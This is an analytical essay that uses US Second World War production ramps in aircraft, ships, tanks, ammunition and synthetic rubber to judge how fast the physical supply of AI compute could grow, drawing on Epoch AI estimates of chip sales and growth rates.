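# Wartime production ramps as evidence on how fast AI compute could be built

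## The question and how a production ramp is measured

A production ramp is a sustained rise in the yearly or monthly output of a physical product. The best-known cases come from the Second World War, when governments largely stopped limiting spending on aircraft, ships and munitions, and factories raised their output many times over within a few years. AI forecasters sometimes use those years as a guide to how fast the world could build AI compute, the total calculating capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems. That capacity depends on physical things: chip factories, the machines inside them, data centers and power plants.

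How fast could the physical supply of AI compute grow if money were no longer the limit, because a government or investors were willing to spend whatever it took?

### Why the answer matters for AI forecasts

Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in supply. Compute that grows 2.5 times a year is about 98 times larger after five years, while compute that grows 4 times a year is about 1,000 times larger. A forecaster who expects more compute to bring more capable systems has to choose one of these rates or one in between.

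So far the leading developers have not had to wait for world supply to grow. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total, because it could take a larger share. Developers can't outpace the world total for long. In Epoch's illustration, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five.

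From then on, a leading developer's compute can grow only about as fast as the world's, so the growth of physical supply matters much more than it has until now. Epoch estimates that keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Epoch doesn't predict that progress will stop. Even flat spending would keep adding chips for years, chip designs would go on improving, and researchers can make progress with a fixed amount of compute.

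### Multipliers, doubling times, stocks and flows

The annual multiplier, *m*, is one year's output divided by the output of the year before. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at its current rate of growth. If growth is steady, output after *t* months is *m* to the power *t*/12 times what it was at the start; setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *m*

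where ln is the natural logarithm. A multiplier of 1.5 means doubling every 20.5 months, a multiplier of 2.5 every 9.1 months, and a multiplier of 10 every 3.6 months.

Multipliers are easy to misread when the starting point is low. A plant that made 2 engines last year and 40 this year has a multiplier of 20, but that is very weak evidence about whether it could go from 40 to 800. Any multiplier should therefore be given with the starting output.

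The flow is what factories produce per year, and the stock is everything installed and working. The two can grow at very different rates. For example, a hypothetical country might own 1,000 cranes and build 100 a year, then triple its crane production every year, with no crane wearing out.

| Year | Cranes built (flow) | Cranes in use at year's end (stock) | Growth of flow | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
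| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | | |
| 1 | 300 | 1,300 | 3.0× | 1.3× |
| 2 | 900 | 2,200 | 3.0× | 1.7× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 4,900 | 3.0× | 2.2× |

Tripling output adds only 30% to the stock in the first year, because the country already had ten years' worth of cranes at the old rate of output. The stock grows about as fast as output only after several years of fast growth in output.

AI compute is well past that first year. Epoch estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common yardstick), and that the stock tripled during 2025. Companies therefore bought roughly 13 million of the 20 million in that year alone. If sales tripled the following year, they would add 40 million and the stock would also triple, to 60 million, so a ramp in the flow would show up in the stock almost at once. Because the stock is so young, retirements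 of old chips hardly matter.

The remaining measure is lag, the time from the decision to fund a program to a stated point, such as the first unit or peak output. The point has to be specified because the first unit may leave the factory years before output peaks. Lag matters more for AI compute than for most products because the supply of compute already grows so quickly. At 2.5 times a year, it grows nearly sixteenfold in three years without any special program. If that trend held, a crash program whose factories opened in the fourth year would add to that much larger flow.

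### Chips made × performance per chip

Wartime planners could not count on next year's bomber doing twice the work of this year's. Chip buyers have come to expect roughly that, and so growth in AI compute has to be split into two factors:

growth in compute = growth in chips made × growth in performance per chip

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database allows a rough version of the split. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (calculations on short, low-precision numbers) by that of the H100. In the quarterly table of January 2026, sales add up to about 2.25 million chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million a year later, a multiplier of 1.2. Measured in H100-equivalents, sales rose from about 1.4 million to 3.9 million, a multiplier of 2.9. Average performance per chip therefore rose by a factor of about 2.4.

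It would be a mistake to conclude that the industry hardly expanded. "One chip" is not a fixed amount of hardware: Nvidia's B200, which took over from the H100 in that period, joins two large pieces of silicon in one package and has a power rating of 1,200 watts against 700. Multiplying each chip in the table by its power rating gives a total of about 1.1 gigawatts for the earlier quarter and 2.1 for the later one. So by watts the physical side of the business roughly doubled, and the compute obtained from each watt rose about 1.4 times. (The table has no power rating for one older Amazon line, which makes the first total slightly too low.)

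The split also changes from one period to the next. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the chip designer Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI processors, rose by about 65% in units and doubled in compute, so most of the growth came from the number of chips. Over a longer period, the number of chips and the compute per chip look about equally important. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports that each grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year in the leading AI supercomputers, citing a paper by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim.

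A wartime production multiplier applies only to the first factor, the number of chips made each year. If a mobilization tripled that number every year while performance per chip kept rising 1.6 times a year, compute would grow 4.8 times a year. That figure is slightly too high, because part of the gain per chip has come from putting more silicon into each one, and the same factories have to make the extra silicon.

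### From wafer to powered data center

The supply chain starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a fab (a chip factory) builds circuits layer by layer. The fab prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The share of chips on each wafer that work is called the yield. Working chips go on to advanced packaging, where a firm such as TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, joins the processor in one unit with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Server makers mount these units on boards and add networking and cooling. The servers then go into a data center, which Epoch estimates needs about twice as much electricity as the chips' combined rated power. Once any spare inventory is gone, the slowest stage limits the output of the whole chain.

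Each handover also takes time, so less compute is running than has been sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Chip sellers may also book a sale before the data center operator has taken delivery. If the delay between sale and operation is one quarter, Epoch's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 implies that about 16 million were running by then. A delay of two quarters implies about 12 million.

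### How fast AI compute grows without mobilization

Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This is the most useful current figure, and because it is a flow, it can be compared directly with wartime output per month or year.

In 2023 the flow grew much faster, roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply raised demand for the H100. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* plausibly explains how the industry could respond so quickly. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories can switch to a new design fairly easily. If that is right, a good part of the 2023 surge came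 from the conversion of existing factories to a new product, which can't continue on that scale once the factories have switched.

The surge also explains why an older, higher estimate is still in circulation. In January 2026 Epoch fitted one trend to all sales since 2022, a period that includes 2023, and got growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The later estimate seems the better baseline, though it may be slightly high for the most recent quarters. Epoch sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, enter the count.

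Estimates of the stock are similar. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times, and the Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the year to the second quarter of 2026. The 4.6 in Li's title is the growth in how many requests the world's chips could serve at once when running AI agents with a long working memory, which depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. It is also a modeled figure, and when Epoch checked the model against a real system, one of Nvidia's newest chips delivered about half the predicted throughput. Peak operations are also a crude measure, but they are safer for comparing years.

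Over a longer period, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, which is again 2.5 times a year. Its dataset includes more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and covers an estimated 10 to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. The growth rate is for the largest machines, not total supply. Epoch AI's series for Nvidia chips alone has grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. Nvidia's chips dominate all of these estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but none of them gives a reason to change the baseline of 2.5.

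The figure is an estimate, because chip companies rarely publish unit sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025) estimates them by dividing revenue by estimated prices for Nvidia and AMD, starting from Broadcom's earnings for Google, and relying largely on the size of known data centers for Amazon. Most of the 90% intervals for individual chips span about a factor of two. Errors that stay in proportion from quarter to quarter don't affect the growth rate, but a wrong price for the newest chip would distort it.

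The 2.5-fold annual growth could reflect the limit of what factories can make or only what buyers chose to spend. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these would produce growth of about 2.2 times a year, so spending and better designs account for most of the 2.5. If spending is the limit, more money would buy faster growth. But the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, as one would expect if demand had exceeded what the supply chain could deliver. Probably spending is the limit at some stages of the chain and factory capacity at others. How much faster production could physically grow remains an open question.

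### The kinds of evidence

No country has ever mobilized to make AI chips, so all the evidence is indirect.

Production records, especially those for American aircraft between 1940 and 1944, show how many times over factories increased their output, and from what base. They contain little about the delay before a ramp, so that has to come from histories of particular programs, which date the funding decision, the first unit and the peak. Statistical studies of individual plants can help explain why output per worker rose, and so help show whether the same causes could operate in a fab, where machines do most of the work. More recent programs, such as COVID-19 vaccines, artillery shells for Ukraine and China's build-up in solar panels and batteries, provide evidence on whether steep ramps are still possible in a modern economy, although none of those products is as hard to make as a leading-edge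 chip.

Engineering comparisons help determine whether whatever made the wartime ramps fast has a counterpart today. They compare the machine tools of 1941 with today's lithography scanners, or the conversion of a car plant with the construction of a fab. The wartime analogy is most likely to fail on this point. A few forecasters have also put wartime rates directly into projections of AI progress. Their projections show how much depends on the rate, but add no new evidence about what the rate would be.

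## US military aircraft output, 1940 to 1944

American factories delivered 6,028 military airplanes in 1940 and 95,272 in 1944. These figures count factory acceptances, meaning planes the military had inspected and taken over. They come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a section of the statistical digest of the Army Air Forces (AAF), the forerunner of today's US Air Force. The table also shows airframe weight for the same years, taken from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the AAF's official history. The airframe is the plane's body without its engines, and the weights include spare parts.

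| Year | Planes accepted | Annual multiplier | Airframe weight (million lb) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | 24.6 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 |

The number of aircraft built per year rose nearly sixteenfold from 1940 to 1944, an average of 2.0 times a year. The growth rate was highest in 1941, when output was rising from a small base, and it fell every year until growth had nearly stopped in 1944. The annual increase in planes kept getting larger until 1943, from about 13,000 in 1941 to 28,000 in 1942 and 38,000 in 1943. Extrapolating 1941's 3.2-fold growth for two more years would have given a forecast of about 200,000 planes for 1943, more than twice the actual output.

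Yearly totals also don't show when growth ended. Monthly acceptances peaked at 9,086 in March 1944 and fell to 6,585 by December, a quarter fewer than in December 1943. The 1.1 multiplier for 1944 therefore covers both a rise and a fall in monthly acceptances.

Some of the jump in 1941 must have come from working existing plants harder rather than building new ones. A factory that already runs day and night can't do this, but before the war most aircraft plants ran little more than one shift. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, puts the industry's capacity in the summer of 1940 at 15,000 planes a year, about two and a half times what it made that year. The estimate may be too high, because military planes were usually much heavier than the civilian ones that made up part of prewar output.

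American aircraft output also grew faster between 1940 and 1944 than output in Japan, Germany or Britain, so using the United States as the reference case means using the fastest of the four. According to *The Production Record*, the number of planes made per year rose by a factor of about 5.9 in Japan, 3.7 in Germany and 1.8 in Britain. Britain had started earlier and made more than twice as many planes as the United States in 1940, so it had less room to multiply its output.

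### Planes, pounds, horsepower and dollars

A light trainer and a four-engine bomber each count as one plane. The average airframe, without spares, weighed about 3,800 pounds in 1940 and 10,100 in 1944, so total weight grew much faster than the number of planes. The US built 15.8 times as many planes in 1944 as in 1940, and they were 2.6 times as heavy on average, so their total weight was about 42 times as high. With spare parts included, total weight rose 45-fold, or 2.6 times a year on average. Total compute can be calculated the same way, by multiplying the number of chips by the performance per chip.

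The shift in types matters most for 1944. Trainer deliveries fell from 19,942 in 1943 to 7,578 in 1944 because the training program needed fewer, while deliveries of all other planes rose by about a third. Plane counts can also overstate growth. German factories made over 50% more planes in 1944 than in 1943, but total airframe weight rose only 23% because they were making more and more single-engine fighters.

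Output of a single aircraft type could grow much faster than total aircraft output. American factories delivered 318 heavy bombers in 1941 and 2,615 in 1942, 8.2 times as many, after planners decided to put more of the industry's effort into them. The 2023 surge in AI chip sales may have had a similar cause, if chipmakers moved capacity over from gaming chips. Neither case shows that a whole industry can grow that fast.

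Output rose less by the other two measures in *The Production Record* than it did by weight. Total engine horsepower grew about 27-fold, and the dollar value of the aircraft grew about 30-fold. Dollar value grew less than weight because planes became cheaper. The average price of a B-17 bomber fell from about $301,000 before 1942 to $204,000 in 1944, and the value per pound across all output fell by about a third.

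Horsepower probably rose less because British and French orders had already paid for a large expansion of engine plants. In the second half of 1940, these plants delivered about four engines for every military plane, compared with fewer than three in 1944. *The Production Record* reports a sixteenfold rise in the number of engines, but its 1940 total covers only July to December, so the true rise was smaller. If the 1940 horsepower total also leaves out January to June, the 27-fold figure is too high as well.

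Horsepower is the measure defined most like AI compute, since both add up the rated performance of every unit made. But airframe weight is the better guide to how fast factories can expand, because it roughly tracks how much physical work the plants did, much as the power rating of AI chips roughly tracks how much hardware the chip industry makes. Weight leaves out improvements in design, and a 1944 fighter was far better than a 1940 fighter of the same weight.

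This allows a fairer comparison with today. Airframe weight grew 2.6 times a year over the whole period and 3.7 times at its fastest, in 1941. AI chip sales, measured in watts, roughly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2025. If they instead grew 2.6 times a year, and compute per watt kept rising about 1.4 times a year, the compute sold annually would grow about 3.6 times a year, compared with 2.5 times a year since 2024. This estimate is rough because the 1.4 comes from a single pair of quarters, but it suggests that a wartime rate would clearly accelerate growth, though not to a different order of magnitude.

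### Workers, floor space and output per worker

*The Production Record* estimates that the industry's workforce grew perhaps sixteenfold and its floor space perhaps twelvefold, counting subcontractors. Each figure allows a separate split of the 45-fold rise in weight:

45 ≈ 16 (workers) × 2.8 (weight per worker)

45 ≈ 12 (floor space) × 3.7 (weight per square foot)

The two estimates can't be multiplied together, because the extra workers and floor space were in the same plants. Both estimates also depend on the starting date. Floor space in the main plants grew more than thirteenfold between January 1940 and December 1943, but only about ninefold from the 1940 average.

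The factor of 2.8 probably understates the productivity gain, because it comes from dividing airframe weight by a workforce that also made engines and propellers. *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944), a report for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, avoids this problem by dividing the airframe weight accepted each month by the number of airframe workers, including an estimate for subcontractors.

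| Month | Airframe workers | Weight accepted (million lb) | Pounds per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1941 | 162,200 | 3.4 | 21 |
| January 1942 | 388,600 | 15.0 | 39 |
| January 1943 | 975,500 | 37.5 | 38 |
| November 1943 | 1,185,500 | 82.4 | 70 |
| May 1944 | 1,063,400 | 102.4 | 96 |

Over the whole period, the weight of aircraft produced each month rose 30-fold, with 6.6 times as many workers each producing 4.6 times as much. In 1941 both the workforce and output per worker grew, and some of the gain per worker came from longer hours. During 1942 output and the workforce both grew 2.5-fold, so output per worker didn't rise. The workforce was only 9% larger in May 1944 than in January 1943, and nearly all the growth in output between those months came from output per worker.

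The 1942 pause makes sense because companies were filling new plants with people who had never built a plane. That December, the AAF's commander, Henry Arnold, told his staff that four of the new bomber plants were running at 20% of capacity or less. The companies had built the plants and hired the workers, but most of the output came later.

The labor needed to build a given model at a given plant fell sharply, which suggests that output per worker did not rise only because large planes take less labor per pound. Between January 1943 and January 1944, the labor needed for a B-17 at Boeing's Seattle plant fell from 35,400 hours to 18,600, and for a P-47 fighter at Republic's Farmingdale plant from 22,200 to 9,100. *The Production Record* lists seven planes, and the smallest fall, for the B-25 bomber, was more than a quarter. It is harder to determine how much of the decline came from experience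 alone, which economists have tried to estimate with learning curves.

Aircraft manufacturers found it easier to recruit workers than to keep them. Total employment in the industry, including engines and propellers, rose from under 100,000 in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943. The expansion began before the armed forces had drafted most young men, and companies later recruited women, who made up about 5% of workers in airframe plants in January 1942 and 40% in August 1944. But so many workers left that in 1942 manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to increase employment by 1,000.

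### From job shops to assembly lines

Before 1939, fifty planes was a large order. Plants made parts in small batches, and skilled mechanics assembled each plane, making adjustments as they went. At that volume, mass production wasn't worth its cost, and designs changed too often to allow it.

After 1940 manufacturers divided the plane into sections and subassemblies and installed specialized precision tools, many of them newly developed. By 1944 they were moving the parts along continuous lines toward final assembly. A new worker then had to learn one small job rather than a trade. Engine plants switched to these methods sooner because engine designs were more stable and car companies already knew how to machine engines in quantity. Ford's Willow Run plant, which had a full bomber assembly line from the start, was slower than most to get going but produced more airframe weight than any other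 plant in 1944.

*The Production Record* concludes that new production techniques mattered more than any other factor. The figures only partly support this, because from January 1941 onward the workforce grew by a larger factor than output per worker. But the new techniques also made much of the hiring possible, since companies couldn't have put a million untrained people to work on airframes without simple, repetitive jobs. The gain came from switching to mass production, which an industry does only once. Chip factories already produce fixed designs in very large numbers, so they can't get the same gain.

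Subcontracting brought in capacity from outside the industry. According to *The Production Record*, subcontractors made about 30% of all airframe weight during the war, while Levenson puts their share at 20%. Exact figures are hard to get because many subcontractors passed work on to others. On these estimates, outside firms added between 25% and 43% to what the prime contractors (the companies with direct government contracts) made themselves.

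At first, the larger aircraft companies did not want to subcontract because they feared training future competitors. Smaller manufacturers did not want the work either, because they preferred their civilian customers, especially carmakers, to an uncertain arms program. Subcontracting spread once aircraft companies had more orders than they could handle and the government had sharply cut civilian production. The change therefore depended on the government's willingness to restrict civilian markets, as well as on money.

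Among engine makers, Wright preferred to build branch plants under its own control, while Pratt & Whitney licensed its designs to Ford, Buick, Chevrolet and others. Wright had been ahead until 1941, but it and its licensees delivered about 219,000 engines, compared with about 339,000 from Pratt & Whitney and its licensees. The licensees made three-fifths of Pratt & Whitney's total, which excludes Packard because it built a Rolls-Royce design. *The Production Record* judges licensing the more effective policy, and the figures are consistent with that, though the companies also differed in other ways.

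Assembly lines work best when the design stays fixed, but combat units kept asking for more armor, guns or fuel, new radio and target-finding equipment, or protection against desert sand and arctic cold. Manufacturers asked the government to freeze designs, but this would have meant sending crews out in planes that no longer suited the fighting. The AAF instead let factories build a standard model and sent many finished planes to modification centers for changes. The first center opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and twelve were operating by July. At their peak the centers employed more than 45,000 people.

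This kept the assembly lines moving, but the production figures left out part of the work. Some planes needed only a dozen hours of modification and others many hundreds, with heavy bombers needing the most. The AAF's own repair depots also did a large share of this work. Accepted planes were therefore not always ready for combat, so the acceptance figures somewhat overstate the supply of usable planes, especially before the summer of 1944, when factories began making more of the changes on the assembly line.

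Aircraft companies found it harder to add managers than workers. The five biggest airframe makers averaged about 3,500 employees each in late 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later. They had to run new plants hundreds or thousands of miles from the home office with only a small core of experienced staff. One study cited in *The Production Record* ranks the time they needed to build working management teams among the main limits on how fast they could expand.

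People at the time disagreed about how much this mattered. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the government's Aircraft Production Board, blamed late deliveries mainly on poor management, while the AAF blamed shortages of materials. Both had an interest in the answer. The AAF, for example, usually took the manufacturers' side in disputes over supplies. The two causes are hard to separate, because a badly run plant may order its aluminum late and then report a shortage.

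### Why output levelled off

Growth in aircraft output slowed in 1943 because factories couldn't meet government demand, and it stopped in 1944 mainly because the government wanted fewer planes.

In January 1942 President Roosevelt called for 125,000 planes in 1943. According to *Production Planning and Organization*, in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, he accepted a reduction to 107,000 in October 1942, and the War Production Board, which directed the war economy, lowered its own goal to 95,000 in June 1943. Factories delivered about 85,000 that year.

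Congress had voted more money than the AAF could spend quickly, so funding was not the obstacle. A planning committee concluded in September 1942 that 125,000 planes would take 40% of the country's military production, at the expense of ships and ground weapons. Machine tools were scarce until the end of 1942, and aluminum until the summer of 1943. Factory space was not the main problem. The plant-expansion chapter of The Army Air Forces in World War II attributes the late deliveries to delays in getting new plants into full production, which it traces to poor management and shortages of materials and labor.

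By April 1943 the AAF had begun to worry about having too many planes. Arnold expected more bombers and fighters by midsummer than his units and schools could use, partly because combat losses had been lower than planned. The official goal for 1944 was still 120,000 planes, and the industry fell far short of it. The shortfall is weak evidence of a supply limit, because the military chiefs kept targets high partly to spur production.

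Other signs from 1944 point to falling demand. The government cut aircraft programs during the year, and employment in plants under AAF supervision fell by more than 20%. Aluminum producers reduced output for fear of a surplus. According to the same chapter of The Army Air Forces in World War II, the country could have made more munitions in 1944 than it did, but the armed forces did not require them.

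Levenson's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more the factories could have built. If the airframe workforce had stayed at its November 1943 peak and each worker had produced as much as in May 1944, monthly output would have been about 114 million pounds, 11% above the actual record. A full year at that rate would have been 1.8 times the output of 1943. Growth would probably have slowed even if demand had held up, unless the companies had found many more workers in a tight labor market. The actual 1944 multiplier of 1.5 therefore understates what the factories could do, and 1943, with a multiplier of 2.4, was the last year in which they were trying to build as many planes as they could.

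## Ships, tanks, ammunition and synthetic rubber in the Second World War

Production of several American war goods grew faster than aircraft production. The table shows four of them, with separate rows for Liberty ships and all merchant ships. The rubber figures come from the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). The others come from the Board's tables, as reprinted in Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996). Annual multipliers are in brackets.

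| Product | Starting base | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | 7 | 597 (85×) | 1,238 (2.1×) | 722 (0.6×) | 1943 |
| All Maritime Commission ships | 136 | 760 (5.6×) | 1,949 (2.6×) | 1,786 (0.9×) | 1943 |
| Tanks | 4,203 | 23,884 (5.7×) | 29,497 (1.2×) | 17,565 (0.6×) | 1943 |
| Ground artillery ammunition (short tons) | 57,476 | 678,203 (11.8×) | 799,850 (1.2×) | 1,447,016 (1.8×) | 1945 |
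| Synthetic rubber (long tons) | 8,383 | 22,434 (2.7×) | 231,722 (10.3×) | 753,111 (3.3×) | 1945 (main type) |

The base for rubber is 1941 output. For the other rows, it is total output over the 18 months from July 1940 to December 1941, so their 1942 multipliers are minimums. The true multipliers could be up to 50% higher.

Output of ships, tanks and shells grew fastest in 1942. In 1943, from a much larger base, ship deliveries rose 2.6-fold, while tank and shell output rose only 1.2-fold. Growth in aircraft output also slowed that year. Synthetic rubber output began to grow rapidly a year later than the rest because companies first had to build the plants.

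### Liberty ships

The Maritime Commission, the federal agency that ordered merchant ships, took delivery of 2,686 Liberty ships by July 1945, almost half of its total. The Liberty was a plain, slow freighter with an old-fashioned steam engine, and every yard built the same basic design. A syndicate under Todd Shipyards and industrialist Henry J. Kaiser's group set up new yards for the program, according to *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*, a history from the surviving Liberty ship SS John W. Brown.

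Ways, the sloping berths where workers put hulls together, are the scarce asset in a shipyard. A yard's yearly output is the number of ways times 365, divided by the days each ship spends on one. At 40 days per ship, a yard can launch nine ships a year from each way. Kaiser therefore moved as much work as he could off the ways. Maritime Reporter (2014) describes his yards as assembly plants, where workers installed thousands of components that other factories had already assembled. The yards also switched from riveting to welding and ran schools for people who had never worked in a trade.

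In the First World War, West Coast yards took an average of 309 days to build a somewhat smaller ship, from laying the keel to delivery. The standard for a Liberty ship was 105 days, according to the magazine Time. Kaiser's Oregon yard used prefabrication to build one in 48 days, though Kaiser admitted to Time that he hadn't known whether the method would work. The Northern Advocate's *Shipbuilding Record* (1942), a short newspaper report, gives an average of 56 days for the 68 Liberty ships that yards delivered in November 1942, ten days fewer than in October.

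All of these counts start at keel-laying, so they miss the work that prefabrication moved to an earlier stage. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3*, a hobbyist's history, says the typical ship of 1943 took 85 days in all, with 35 days of fabrication, 40 on the ways and 10 of fitting out. Labor per ship fell much less than building time, reportedly by about a third. The best yards were not typical, since the average ship took 574,000 hours of labor and Oregon needed only 352,000. One Kaiser yard launched a ship less than five days after laying the keel, which Maritime Reporter calls a publicity stunt.

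A yard's output depends most on how long each ship occupies a slipway. Cutting the time from keel laying to delivery from 105 days to about 50 would let the same yard build roughly twice as many ships, and Liberty ship deliveries did double in 1943. Yards may also have added slipways over the same period, so faster building probably explains only part of the increase.

Deliveries fell in 1944 partly because the yards were switching to other types of ship. That year they delivered 104 of the faster Victory ships, up from none in 1943, and 141 attack transports, up from 7. Total ship production, including naval ships, still rose by about 5% in value.

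### Cracked hulls

A government board of investigation looked at 4,694 welded merchant ships of all types, and according to the welding institute TWI, 970 of them, about one in five, had suffered fractures. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality* cites the board's finding that the main deck or the bottom had broken completely in 25 ships. Eight of those, fewer than one in 500 of all the ships investigated, were lost at sea, and structural failures killed 26 people.

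The board blamed the fractures on notches, which are sharp corners or flaws that concentrate stress, and on steel that was too sensitive to notches at the temperatures in which the ships sailed. Haste was part of the problem. In one class of tanker, half of the fractures began in welds unrelated to weak points in the design, which suggests poor workmanship. But better welding would not have been enough. The *Schenectady*, a tanker that broke in two, was built with steel of a quality that had served well in riveted ships. Builders had adopted welding at full scale before anyone knew how this steel would behave in welded ships. The Ship Structure Committee later reviewed further failures and saw no reason to amend the board's conclusions.

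Early in the war, the Allies were losing ships faster than they could replace them, so it was reasonable to risk cracks in order to build faster. Nearly all of the ships that cracked survived. Chipmakers have less room to trade quality for speed, because a small flaw can make a chip useless.

### Tanks and the car industry

The United States made 35 tanks between 1918 and 1933, each a different model, and 309 in 1940. Given the 1940 figure and the 18-month total, it must have made between about 3,900 and 4,200 in 1941, at least twelve times as many as the year before. Output rose about sixfold in 1942 and then nearly stopped growing.

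The United States had an enormous car industry but no tank industry to expand. Chrysler, a carmaker that became the first big tank manufacturer, received its first tank blueprints and first order only in mid-1940. By early 1943, 18 companies were making tanks, armored cars and other combat vehicles. The car companies had buildings, machine shops, managers who knew how to run mass production, and many parts suppliers. The government freed all of these for war work when it stopped civilian car production.

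Conversion was easiest where the military product was similar to the civilian one. Output of military trucks at least tripled in 1942, to 647,000, and then stayed flat for two years. The heaviest trucks took longer, with output rising about 1.6-fold in 1943 and 1.4-fold in 1944, when the War Production Board still listed them among its critical programs.

A tank also needs things that no car plant made, such as guns and shells, and the armed services ran many of the plants that produced them. Gropman concludes that conversion alone could not have supplied the munitions the country needed. Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to almost $8.5 billion in 1942, even though the new plants diverted materials and machinery from current production.

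Tank output fell by 40% in 1944 after the government curtailed the program, so the fall doesn't show a limit on what the factories could make. The slow growth in 1943 could reflect either factories running at capacity or satisfied demand.

### Artillery ammunition

American shell production ramped up twice in the war, and the second ramp is more informative. Factories made 353,000 rounds for the 105-millimeter howitzer in 1941 and 10.5 million in 1942, a 30-fold increase from a very low base. Production of heavy artillery rounds rose from 675,000 to 6.2 million over the same period. It then fell by 9% in 1943, and in the first quarter of 1944 the annual rate was only 3.9 million.

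By the last quarter of 1944 the rate was 15.2 million a year, nearly four times as high. The fighting in Europe had proved harder than planners expected, and the armed forces had sharply raised their orders. Part of the increase must have come from restarting capacity that already existed in 1942. Even so, the rate was about 2.5 times the 1942 average, a large increase for an established industry. The ramp was still going when the war ended. In the first seven months of 1945, monthly tonnage of all ground artillery ammunition was about 50% above the 1944 average.

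Shells are simple objects, however, and the government paid for most of the capacity. It financed 85% of construction in the military explosives industry.

### Synthetic rubber

Synthetic rubber is the most useful of these cases for judging a chip ramp, because output could grow only as fast as companies built chemical plants for a process that American industry had hardly used. The need was urgent because the Allies had stockpiled too little natural rubber before the war, as the CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* points out, and Japan then captured most of the plantations.

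The main type of synthetic rubber was GR-S, short for "government rubber-styrene". Chemical plants made butadiene and styrene, then joined their molecules into long chains. The educational site PSLC gives GR-S output as 3,721 tons in 1942 and 182,259 in 1943, a 49-fold increase. Output rose another 3.7-fold in 1944, to 670,268 tons, and reached 756,042 in 1945.

The ability to make synthetic rubber was already about two decades old, according to *The Synthetic Rubber Program*, a history from the Library of Congress's Technical Reports and Standards. But before anyone could build the plants, the companies and the government had to settle which process to use, where the raw materials would come from and how much scarce construction material each plant would need. They agreed on a common formula only in March 1942, according to a Technical Reports and Standards page.

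The choice of how to make butadiene nearly stalled the program. The U.S. Senate's *Synthetic Rubber* (1958) reports that in April 1942 almost all of the planned butadiene was to come from petroleum or natural gas, using methods that nobody had proven on a large scale. Standard Oil was designing its process from limited laboratory tests. Factories in Russia, Poland and Germany had made butadiene from alcohol for years, and alcohol plants were simpler and needed fewer scarce materials. Petroleum promised cheaper rubber, but that mattered less in 1942 than it would have in peacetime.

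In May the government raised the alcohol-based part of the program from 40,000 to 220,000 tons a year. It could do so because the country had surplus grain and idle distilling capacity. Distilleries made about 40% less spirits in 1940 than in 1936. So even this new industry got part of its raw material by converting existing capacity. According to the study, the advocates of alcohol proved right about speed. Officials were wrong about other technical matters too, such as the purification of butadiene. They told the chemist Chaim Weizmann that it posed no particular problem, but it troubled the plants throughout the war.

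By the summer Congress was so frustrated that it voted to set up an independent rubber agency. President Roosevelt vetoed the bill and instead appointed a three-person Rubber Survey Committee. The committee recommended adding 140,000 long tons of yearly capacity for the main type of rubber and making no further substitutions in the existing plans.

Construction then moved quickly. At Institute, West Virginia, which became the largest government rubber plant, builders started on the rubber units in August 1942, and the units were running seven months later. The West Virginia Encyclopedia says that nearly 7,000 men worked there at the peak, in twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week. The government paid for 97% of the industry's construction. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) counts around 51 plants under government control. Private companies ran them and shared their patents.

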